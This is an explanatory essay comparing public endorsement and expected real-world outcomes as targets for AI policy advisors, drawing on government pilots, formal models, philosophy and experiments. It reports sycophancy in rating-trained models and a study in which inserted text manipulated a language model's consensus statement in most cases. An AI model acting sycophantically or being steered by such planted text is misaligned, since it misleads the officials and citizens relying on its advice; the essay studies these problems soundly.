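# Should AI policy advisors optimize public endorsement or expected real-world outcomes?

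## What an AI policy advisor does and where the two objectives disagree

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that recommends or assesses public policies for the people who decide on them, such as ministers, civil servants, legislators or voters. Most current advisors run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

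The builders of an AI policy advisor must decide what makes one recommendation better than another. One possible standard is public endorsement, the approval people give a policy as they now understand it, measured by vote, poll or rating. Another is expected outcomes, the consequences of a policy under the best available forecast, valued by what the affected people care about. The two often favour the same policy. They diverge when many people hold false beliefs about how a policy works and, less obviously, when a few people have a lot at stake and many have only a little. A third standard, informed endorsement, is the approval people give, or would give, once they hold accurate beliefs about a policy's effects.

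### Advice in government today

The British innovation charity Nesta built Policy Atlas, a tool that finds and summarises policy evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which 50 officials, ten in the Cabinet Office and 40 in the health department, used it on live policy questions for several weeks. A research officer in the health department said it saved a great deal of time in finding out what other jurisdictions had done, but did not change the time needed to understand and weigh the evidence. Beyond a list of foreign examples, officials wanted to know what outcomes each policy had achieved, how credible the evidence was, and whether the conditions that made it work existed in the UK. These are all requests for help with forecasting. The tool's makers reported this feedback, which covers speed and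 usefulness but not whether the resulting policies were any better.

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, sorts responses to public consultations into themes so that officials can see how often each one comes up. The incubator's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes the ranking of themes as "the key driver of policy recommendations". For a review of the water sector, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of expert reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The tool's figure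 is higher partly because it is easier to match either of two groups than to match one in particular. The gap is smaller on F1, a common measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, where Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. Even perfect sorting would not measure public endorsement, because the people who answer consultations select themselves. The government plans a full rollout in 2027, and departments currently have to join a waitlist, according to its guidance page *Consult* (2026).

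The United Arab Emirates uses AI to advise its cabinet. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* names a National Artificial Intelligence System as an advisory member of the Council of Ministers from January 2026. In September 2026 the cabinet added a Cabinet AI Advisor, in which 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item and make recommendations. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, lists impact, global best practice and national priorities as the basis for this advice, but not public opinion. At the same meeting ministers approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with the support of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. AI may therefore have a larger role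 in cabinet decisions than the word "advisor" suggests.

Albania's government gave a ministerial role to an AI system called Diella, and 39 opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the presidential decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected the request in October 2026, largely because it found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that it could not review decrees of that kind. But it also stressed that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

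Advice can shape a decision long before anyone makes a recommendation. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents an experiment by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge, who tested four ways of using AI to read policy documents on 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, so officials have to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight themselves, and their choice affects what evidence a government acts on. The stakes may grow as AI speeds up technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade or less, too fast for ordinary political deliberation, so they want people to start building and testing AI tools for collective decision-making and advice now.

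### The three targets in symbols

Take a population of n people, a policy x, and the status quo, written 0. Person i's values vᵢ give each possible outcome ω a number for how good or bad i considers it. These values need not be selfish, and can cover i's own rent, the neighbours' rent, or whether the street keeps its character. Person i's beliefs bᵢ are the probabilities i assigns to each outcome given each policy. The best forecast, p, assigns these outcomes the probabilities that the available evidence best supports, though it can be wrong.

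For any set of probabilities q, the value that i can expect from policy x is

Vᵢ(x, q) = Σ q(ω | x) · vᵢ(ω), summing over all outcomes ω.

The three targets are then:

- Public endorsement: E(x) = the share of people for whom Vᵢ(x, bᵢ) > Vᵢ(0, bᵢ)
- Informed endorsement: I(x) = the share of people for whom Vᵢ(x, p) > Vᵢ(0, p)
- Expected outcomes: W(x) = Σ Vᵢ(x, p), summing over all people i

Where voters choose between two policies, the rival policy takes the place of the status quo in the first two formulas.

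I differs from E only in using the forecast's probabilities instead of each person's own beliefs. W uses the same probabilities as I but adds up gains and losses instead of counting people. Public endorsement and expected outcomes can therefore disagree for two unrelated reasons. People may be mistaken about what a policy does, and even if they are right, counting people may give someone who gains a little the same weight as someone who loses a lot.

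The sum in W assumes that one person's gains and another's losses can be measured on a common scale. Money is the usual measure, but it is imperfect because £600 a year matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Dividing W by n gives average utility, which economists call utilitarian social welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this average as its benchmark for AI training. The paper writes it as AvgUtil(x) = E[u(x)], the mean over the population of each user's utility u(x) for an option x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Users in the paper's model have no separate beliefs about consequences, so any failures in the model come only from how their preferences are counted.

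### An invented example: a rent cap or new building

Suppose a city has to choose between capping rents and allowing much more new housing. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In this city, 65% of households think the cap would save them £600 a year and new building would cost them £100. The other 35% think the cap would cost them £100 and building would save them £400. The best forecast is that the minority's figures are right for every household in the city. In the forecast, landlords respond to the cap by letting fewer homes, and the shortage costs tenants more than the cap saves them. Economists call this an equilibrium effect, a consequence of people and firms changing their behaviour in response to a policy.

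| | Share of households | Cap, as they believe | Building, as they believe | Cap, best forecast | Building, best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 65% | +£600 | −£100 | −£100 | +£400 |
| Minority | 35% | −£100 | +£400 | −£100 | +£400 |

The cap wins the vote by 65 to 35, so an advisor aiming at public endorsement recommends it. An advisor aiming at expected outcomes recommends building, because the forecast is that building leaves the average household £400 a year better off, while the cap leaves it £100 a year worse off. The £500 difference is an average across all households in the city, including those that voted for the cap.

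In this version, the two objectives disagree only because people hold false beliefs. Adding up the benefits people expect, instead of counting votes, would still favour the cap, because by their own beliefs it is worth £355 to the average household (0.65 × 600 − 0.35 × 100) and building only £75. Correcting everyone's beliefs would remove the disagreement completely, but building can win a majority without that. It starts with 35% support and needs just over 15 more points from the 65% majority, so a little over 23% of that majority (15/65) would have to change their minds.

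As in the example, surveys find widespread doubt that new housing lowers rents. The effects of real rent controls are more complicated than a single figure of −£100 and have to be determined from evidence.

Now suppose that half of the majority, 32.5% of all households, also want a secure tenancy, which the table leaves out. Knowing that a sudden rent rise will not force them to move is worth £600 a year to them, and only the cap provides that security. These households accept the forecast that the cap will cost them £100, but they still prefer it because its total value to them is £500 (−100 + 600), compared with £400 for building. Informed support for building over the cap therefore cannot exceed 67.5%, however good the information campaign.

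The result depends on the wording of the ballot. Every informed household would choose new building over no change, since each gains £400. The 67.5% figure appears only when the ballot offers a choice between building and the cap, and a pollster could truthfully report either result.

Expected outcomes still favour building, which is worth £400 to the average household, compared with £95 for the cap. But that comparison depends on how much the secure tenancy is worth. A household votes for the cap if it values the tenancy at more than £500 a year, and its vote counts the same whether the figure is £501 or £5,000. If the figure is £2,000, the informed vote is still 67.5% for building, but the cap is now worth £550 to the average household (−100 + 0.325 × 2,000), so the expected-outcomes advisor recommends the cap. The recommendation changes at about £1,540. Everyone in this version knows the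 facts, and the majority still votes for the option with the lower average value, so it is wrong to describe the expected-outcomes target as whatever people would vote for if they knew the facts.

### Disagreements over facts and disagreements over values

The two kinds of disagreement are easy to tell apart in the example. If changing a household's beliefs but not its values would change its preference, the disagreement is about facts.

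To separate real people's values from their beliefs, an advisor has to ask them questions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, discuss a method, which they credit to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that amounts to asking, "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" They consider it a real but partial improvement on taking people's reactions at face value. People's existing views can also influence their answers to the hypothetical, and the method still tries to reach accuracy through preferences, without checking the result against the world. They also cite psychological research in which people conflate moral and factual claims and judge convenient claims more probable. For example, a tenant who says she values security at £600 a year may be overestimating her risk of eviction, in which case part of the £600 reflects a belief rather than a value. The distinction is sound in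 theory, but applying it is likely to produce borderline cases.

The two kinds of disagreement call for different responses. Information can settle the first, but the second needs a bargain, a vote, or a better option. In the rent example, once it is clear that the holdouts understand the cap's effects and want security, an advisor can look for a tenancy law that provides security without the cap's drawbacks, and offer it together with new building. An advisor that wrongly assumed they were misinformed would keep explaining the cap's effects instead.

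Choosing expected outcomes as the target still requires someone to decide which outcomes count. Kazeev and Phan, who favour grading AI advice by results, concede that a recommendation about schools can be scored on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and that picking one is a value judgement where people contest the goal. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a £3.7 billion probation reform that the British Ministry of Justice launched in 2014, paying private companies by results. The share of offenders who reoffended then fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, which more than cancelled the improvement. An advisor told to reduce the share of people who reoffend could have counted the reform as a modest success, while one told to reduce crime would have called it a failure. Neither advisor could have warned of the problem early,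 because reoffending data takes two years to arrive.

A user can also write the objective into the request. RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) uses ideas from operations research, the mathematics of finding the best option under constraints, to write prompts that fit an AI system's policy options to stated objectives, stakeholder needs and resource limits. It tests this on a plan to reduce violent crime. A similar prompt could ask for the policy with the best expected outcome among those that at least half the public would accept. That would combine the two objectives, though someone would still have to decide how to combine them.

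### How models learn from human ratings

A developer can build a target into an advisor through training without ever stating one. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which assigns each answer a score, so that the scores make the observed choices as likely as possible. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model.

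Suppose the raters are households from the invented city, and each compares a memo recommending the cap with one recommending new building. They have only their own beliefs to judge by, and 65% prefer the memo on the cap. The reward model learns to score that memo higher, and the finished advisor recommends the cap, though nobody told it to follow public opinion. Kazeev and Phan write that such feedback rewards whatever feels right given the rater's prior views, even when the same rater, asked directly, would say that accuracy comes first. These ratings are foresight feedback, which people give before they know the consequences of the advice. Developers can improve on them by hiring expert raters or having raters check sources. They also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but the effects of a rent law take years to appear, too late to be used in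 training.

The method also loses some of the information about how much each person has at stake, though not all of it. Gölz and colleagues use a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks answer x over answer y with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here β sets how reliably a person's choices follow their real preferences. Someone who barely cares will choose almost at random, and someone who cares a great deal will nearly always choose the same way, so how often a person picks an answer partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. But this frequency soon levels off as preferences get stronger. With β = 5, a person whose utilities for the two answers differ by 0.45 picks the better one about 90% of the time, and doubling the difference to 0.9 raises that only to about 99%.

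Standard training then fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices, as if they all came from one person, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical" user. They measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. They prove that if each person supplies a single comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ), which is about 2.5 for β = 5. At that value, even the best possible method gives some population only about two-fifths of the average utility available. Standard training can do much worse, and in some settings its distortion grows exponentially in β. A population whose members all have similar amounts at stake would lose far less than these worst cases. The secure-tenancy households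 are closer to the worst case, because one option is worth a great deal to a minority and the other is worth a moderate amount to everyone else.

### What expert consensus can show

If the public's beliefs are unreliable, an advisor might defer to what experts agree on. Agreement among economists is evidence about p, the forecast. If 95 out of 100 housing economists expect a cap to raise what the average tenant pays, that is a strong reason to enter a negative effect in the cap's forecast column. But it is not evidence about whether a secure tenancy is worth £600 or £2,000 a year, which is for the tenants to judge.

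A consensus can also be weaker than it sounds, because counting experts, like counting voters, ignores how strongly each person holds a view. Suppose every member of a panel thinks there is a 60% chance that a rent cap will reduce the supply of rented homes. A poll that asks whether they expect supply to fall will show unanimous agreement, even though each of them sees a 40% chance that it won't. Experts who trained on the same studies can also make the same mistakes. And agreement about rent caps in general may not apply to a particular city's cap, which is why the officials in Kanders's interviews asked whether the conditions behind a foreign success were present in the UK.

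Careful reading of the research often yields findings that are narrower than a consensus but more useful. Gilbert describes a 2022 directive that told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources defended it by saying that soft language had damaged public confidence in the justice system, but Gilbert found no polling on whether the public had a view. Sixty years of research on labelling gives mixed support to the well-known claim that calling people criminals makes them criminals. The more modest finding that labels change how others treat a person is well supported. Gilbert found no causal study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. An advisor could have reported all of this, including the lack of causal evidence, and let ministers decide how much weight to give the public's feelings.

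Pollsters often blur this division of labour by asking experts whether a government *should* adopt a policy. An economist who answers no may expect the policy to fail, or may expect it to work but dislike who pays for it. A single percentage does not distinguish these two reasons.

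## The case for recommending what the public endorses

Defenders of public endorsement argue that being right about a policy, as housing economists may be about rent caps, does not entitle experts to impose it. They also argue that everyone who must live under a society's rules should have an equal say in them, that the public knows things no forecaster does, and that people can check and reverse a vote more easily than a calculation inside a machine. An AI advisor built on this view acts as a delegate, a representative that does what its constituents say they want.

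### Why being right is not enough

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the premise that people need common laws on housing, tax and schools but disagree about what those laws should be, even when they are well informed and argue in good faith. They cannot settle the matter by appealing to the right answer, because that is what they disagree about. Counting each person's view once lets a society act without dismissing anyone's judgement.

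Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, adds that a society must treat people as equals in a way they can see. Everyone's idea of the common good is fallible and leans towards their own interests and experience. If a group of experts imposes its view, other people have reason to suspect that their interests counted for less, however fair the experts tried to be. When everyone has an equal vote, even those who lose can see that they were treated as equals. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that the same principle supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, and so limits what a majority may do. An advisor that followed him would not recommend taking away a minority's civil rights, even if the public endorsed it.

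In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) similarly argues that you should obey a law when everyone had an equal say in making it, because "by disobeying it you fail to respect our equality". A tenant who voted for the rent cap and lost could accept new building for that reason, but she would have no such reason if an AI system had imposed it after calculating that she was mistaken.

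David Estlund accepts that some people know more about policy than others, but denies that this gives them authority over the rest. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having any right to make her eat it. In Estlund's view, a claim to rule must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* also describes his demographic objection, that any test of expertise will probably select people from similar backgrounds, whose shared biases will lead them to misjudge what is good for everyone. But Estlund does not think a fair procedure is enough. He also expects democracy to do better than chance at reaching good decisions, so his theory gives little support to a public that reliably chooses worse than chance.

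All these arguments concern who decides, and it is less clear how far they apply to an advisor that only recommends.

The encyclopedia credits Douglas Rae with a more self-interested argument for majority rule. Suppose three people face a long series of yes-or-no decisions, and each is equally likely to favour either side. Under majority rule, each gets their way 75% of the time, losing only when both of the others disagree. If one of them decides everything, that person always gets their way and the other two do half the time, for an average of 67%. Someone who does not know which side they will be on therefore does best under majority rule. The argument fails for a permanent minority and, like any count of votes, it doesn't account for how much each person has at stake.

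### What the public knows

The American philosopher John Dewey wrote that democracy involves a discussion that "uncovers social needs and troubles". Experts may know best how to solve a problem and still need the public to tell them what the problems are. In the rent example, a forecaster could predict rents accurately without learning that a third of households badly wanted a secure tenancy. The vote for the cap would at least suggest that the forecast had left something out, though someone would have to ask those households why they wanted the cap.

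When people have political power, governments also pay attention to needs they would otherwise neglect. The encyclopedia cites research showing that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the right to vote in 1965. It also quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Sen attributes this to the strong incentive that elections and critical newspapers give politicians to respond. Both examples are stronger evidence that votes make leaders listen than that voters choose the right policies.

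### When a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument that majorities choose well is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer, and their votes are independent. For an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

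P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such voters, the figure is nearly 98%.

The same arithmetic works against the majority when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. In the rent example, only 35% of households had accurate beliefs. If each voter had a 35% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters would almost never be right.

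Independence is also hard to achieve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other's votes, but not from relying on the same evidence, concepts or misleading news story. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right on 70% of questions, but a common misconception lowers that chance to 45% on the other 30%. On average, each voter is right 52% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 voters would be right about 90% of the time. Instead, the majority would be right about 70% of the time, because it would almost always be right on the first set of questions and almost always wrong on the second. Adding more voters would not raise that figure above 70%.

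That is still better than the 52% a single voter achieves. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem for such cases, in which large crowds are fallible but more accurate than small groups. It requires voters to be competent at least as often as they are misled. This may be true across all political questions but false for a particular topic, so an advisor needs to know what kind of question it faces. If surveys show that people's mistakes about a policy tend to be in the same direction, a large majority is poor evidence that the policy works.

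Jury theorems also apply only to questions that have a correct answer independent of the vote. They can support the public's judgement about whether a rent cap would reduce the supply of homes, but they are much harder to apply to the question of how much tenants should value security.

Voters may not need accurate beliefs about policy to vote sensibly. *Seemingly Irrational Voting*, a post on an online forum, describes a hypothetical voter who cannot tell good policies from bad and does not know which experts to trust. Her best strategy is to vote for the government if her life has improved and against it if it has not. Politicians facing voters like her do best by improving most people's lives. This could explain why rent control has majority support in the United States but limited adoption, although the post presents no data to test this. The strategy's main drawback is that it rewards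 politicians for policies that bring short-term gains but whose harms appear after they leave office.

People also seem willing to share decisions with those who know more. *People’s preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) reports two studies in which people wanted all three groups involved, with different weights for each. These replies make voters look more sensible, but they do not support following a poll on an untested policy, because voters who judge governments by results are endorsing the results, and those who want experts involved are asking for more than their own first impressions.

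### Checking and reversing decisions

Anyone can recount votes, and voters who regret a decision can often reverse it at the next election. A welfare calculation is harder to challenge. In the rent example, the recommendation changes once a secure tenancy is worth more than about £1,540 a year to the households that want it. If an AI system estimates that worth internally, tenants cannot see or dispute the estimate. The same is true of the weight the system gives to a pound in a poor household compared with a rich one.

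Many people already feel they have little control over government. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment in the UK, asked 1,198 people about government decisions on tax, welfare and bail. They tended to agree that anonymous forces beyond their control make decisions affecting their lives, with an average score of 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7. In 49% of responses they wanted the government to use less AI, and in 19% they wanted more.

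The objection is strongest when the calculation is hidden. An advisor that aimed at expected outcomes could publish its forecasts, values and weights, and let critics rerun the analysis with their own. An advisor trained on approval ratings can be just as opaque, because its reward model is also a set of numbers that nobody voted on.

People can also manipulate an AI system that measures public opinion. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from a deliberation in the UK to test language models that turn a group's opinions into a consensus statement. He inserted text designed to push the model towards one side. With one small model, this changed the statement's stance (agreement, disagreement or ambiguity) in 57.9% of cases. Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable, and an accurate count matters most for them. A set of defences reduced the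 rate to 20.2%, which is still far too high for a system that replaces a ballot.

### Democratic AI: training a system to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system trained at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to design a policy that people would vote for. The study used an online investment game for groups of four. In each round, players received coins, chose how many to put into a common fund, and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. One player always received 10 coins. The other three all received the same amount, which was 10 in some groups and less in others. Players earned real money.

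The rule affects how much players contribute. If everyone receives an equal share, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 coins, so players earn more by contributing nothing and sharing what the others put in. If the rule favours poorer players too heavily, the rich player stops contributing and the fund shrinks. To stay popular, a rule has to work despite these equilibrium effects.

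The researchers first collected data from people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested this rule against rival rules with new groups of people, then used the results to improve the simulation and train again.

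The table compares three rival rules. The payouts come from a worked example in which the rich player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of their coins, producing a fund of 17.6. The last column gives the AI-designed rule's actual vote share against each rival, across all levels of inequality.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives | Votes for the AI's rule |
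|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When inequality was greatest, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result not reliably different from a tie.

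The researchers also trained a system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, it produced a rule that paid mostly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But when people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. Overall, 57.2% preferred the original AI rule to this one. The original rule also won 63.3% of the vote against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

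These results are good evidence that a system trained to win votes need not pander to a majority's first impulse. But the voters had no reason to vote tactically, because each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the group's votes. They had also played ten rounds under each rule before choosing, so their votes were hindsight feedback, meaning judgements made after seeing the consequences. Poorer players who had heard the rules described but not played under them might well have voted for the one that paid mostly to them.

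A city cannot easily give its residents the experience that players had in the game. The game took less than half an hour, while the effects of a rent cap take years to appear and depend on what else happens in the meantime. A rule in the game could win votes only through the coins it paid out, but an advisor that writes memos can also win approval by sycophancy, which means saying what pleases the person rating it instead of what is true or useful.

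Koster and colleagues warn that their method could favour a majority and harm a minority, and suggest building protections for minorities into the training objective. They describe it as a way to design policies, and reject its use for "AI government" without human decision-makers.

### AI representatives in place of people

Most people do not have time to study every policy, so an AI system might take part in discussions on their behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 people in the United States. Each person took part in three processes in random order, each on a different AI safety topic. In every process, the task was to divide a budget among four priorities.

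In the first process, direct discussion, the participant debated four AI agents playing other people, while a separate AI system drafted the policy. In the second, an AI representative interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy, using four simulated interviews to represent other people.

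Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for AI representatives and 6.1 for the single AI system. They rated direct discussion and AI representatives as about equally fair, and both as fairer than the single system. People therefore valued having a representative argue for them, but were most satisfied when they could take part directly.

The researchers checked whether people preferred direct discussion because their representatives had misreported their views. Participants' ratings of how accurately the agents represented them explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. This fits the philosophers' claim that having a say matters in itself, though there could be other explanations, such as people enjoying a discussion more than an interview. Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more after direct discussion (an average of 15.4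 percentage points, compared with 13.9), so people who send a representative may miss a chance to reconsider.

The experiment measured satisfaction and perceived fairness, but not whether the budgets would have made AI safer. Its direct discussions also included only one human. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare AI representatives with a discussion among people.

Giving each person one AI agent does not give them an equal say if some people can afford a better agent or know how to instruct it. In nearly 6,000 discussions between AI agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models.

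AI representatives can also misjudge what people want. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on choices between policy proposals that 267 Brazilians made during the 2022 presidential election. The models then predicted a new person's choices from basic facts such as age, education and political leaning. They were right roughly 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models, or agents that interview people first, may do better. But the models in this study were more accurate for liberals and people with a college education than for others.

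### How much say people would give AI

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions was 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. Average support for AI or robots making decisions instead of politicians was 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan. Nearly four in five British respondents gave replacing politicians in this way the lowest possible score.

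People are more open to AI having a minor share in decisions. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports three studies in which British respondents gave AI considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to have an advisory role and thought it better suited to decisions with little ideological content. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. Support has been lower in actual elections. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate running as an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018, but an "AI mayor" candidate won only 516 in 2022.

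The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public input into AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would like their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7% wanted AI to decide for them, while 49.7% wanted AI to help them understand the issues and then decide for themselves. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The participants were mostly young, urban internet users, so these figures do not describe the world's population. But their answers match Estlund's distinction between knowing best and having the right to rule.

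An advisor that follows public endorsement would also have to respect what people think about its own role. Almost half of Pickering and colleagues' UK respondents gave the lowest score even to AI that only helps members of parliament, so by that standard Parliament should be slow to use such an advisor.

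## The case for recommending what is expected to work best

People usually want a policy for its effects. A tenant who votes for a rent cap wants a lower rent and a home she can stay in. If the cap will give her neither, an advisor that recommends it leaves her worse off, even though it did what she asked. Supporters of optimizing expected outcomes therefore want an AI advisor to act as a trustee, doing what it judges best for the people it represents. They can accept that the public should decide which results are worth having, but they doubt that a poll is a good way to find which policy will produce them.

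### Burke's trustee

Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the trustee in November 1774, just after the voters of Bristol elected him to the British Parliament. He was answering Henry Cruger, the city's other member, who had said that his will ought to be subservient to the voters', according to Bristol Ideas (2022). Burke agreed that the voters' will should prevail if government were a matter of will. But he thought it was a matter of "reason and judgment", and he saw no sense in deciding before the discussion had taken place. In the text published by University of Chicago Press, he says that a representative should always put his constituents' interests before his own and treat their opinions with "high respect". But he also owes them his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

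An editor's note to Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* suggests that Burke was right on the issues where he defied his constituents. They were unhappy enough that he had no chance of winning in 1780, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Bristol's voters could remove a trustee they disliked, but voters could not remove an AI advisor unless somebody gave them that power. Bristol's voters also had little evidence of how good Burke's judgement was, and modern versions of his argument try to provide such evidence by keeping track records.

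### Why voters' mistakes may not cancel out

Burke did not explain why voters would judge policies badly, but the economist Bryan Caplan offers an explanation in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006). He argues from survey data that voters' errors on economic questions mostly lean the same way. If the errors were spread evenly around the truth, people who overestimate the benefits of immigration would offset those who underestimate them, and the average voter would be about right.

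Economists often attribute voters' mistakes about policy to rational ignorance, meaning that one vote is so unlikely to change the result that studying policy isn't worth the trouble. Caplan thinks this explains too little, because people who merely lacked information would be unsure, whereas many voters are confident and get angry when contradicted. HePro­poses instead a theory of rational irrationality, in which people indulge in pleasant beliefs, such as that foreigners are to blame for their country's economic problems, when doing so does them little harm. Being wrong about immigration policy will probably have no consequences for the person who is wrong, whereas underestimating the dangers of heavy drinking may ruin their life.

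A mistaken vote in the invented city can cost the voter very little. Suppose the city has 100,000 households, and a single vote has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding between the rent cap and new building. If choosing the cap costs the average household £500 a year, a mistaken vote for it has an expected cost of half a penny a year to the voter's household and £500 a year to the city as a whole. Caplan compares this to pollution, where each person is barely affected by their own contribution but the total can make everyone's life unpleasant. People who rate an AI system's policy memos are in much the same position as these voters.

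Caplan finds that voters unselfishly support whatever they believe is best for society. In his view, they want a better society but are mistaken about how to get one, which makes the case for expected outcomes easier to put in their own terms. He accepts that people have a right to make their own mistakes when a choice affects only themselves, but argues that this right does not extend to voting, because everyone has to live with the result.

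Voters can also overlook a policy's effects when each person's share is tiny. In *Worlds Apart* (2026), the economist Alan Blinder imagines a tax break that gives ten people $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. The result is a net loss of $10 million, but the winners will lobby and donate while the losers barely notice. An advisor that added up the effects would flag the loss.

Caplan's remedies go much further than advice. He would leave more decisions to markets, and he suggests letting the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, strike down laws as "uneconomical". He also floats giving graduates extra votes, which is open to Estlund's demographic objection. His diagnosis doesn't require any of these remedies. An advisor leaves everyone's voting rights unchanged, although voters can ignore good advice, just as they can hold false beliefs, without personal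 consequences. If Caplan is right, such an advisor would mostly influence policy through officials, who in his account can usually depart a little from public opinion without losing their jobs.

### Competence within limits

Kazeev and Phan apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that developers should train AI systems to be competent, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and the law, and should stop treating people's aggregated preferences as the target.

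Supporters of this approach begin by noting that people say they want accuracy from AI but tend to reward agreement. Hiring raters does not solve this problem, because raters who lack expertise judge answers by their fluency, confidence and length.

Kazeev and Phan argue that even sincere and widely shared attitudes can keep a society in a bad state. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard these attitudes as reasonable adaptations to bad institutions, not as character flaws. They worry that an AI system that adopted the same attitudes would help people exploit bad institutions and so help those institutions survive. This is a better argument against AI that copies local habits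 than against AI that follows votes on policy, because someone who needs connections to find a job might still vote for a law that made them unnecessary.

The proposal borrows its structure from constrained optimisation. If C(a) is the competence of an answer a, and F is the set of answers that are accurate, honest and lawful, the system should

choose a to maximise C(a), subject to a being in F.

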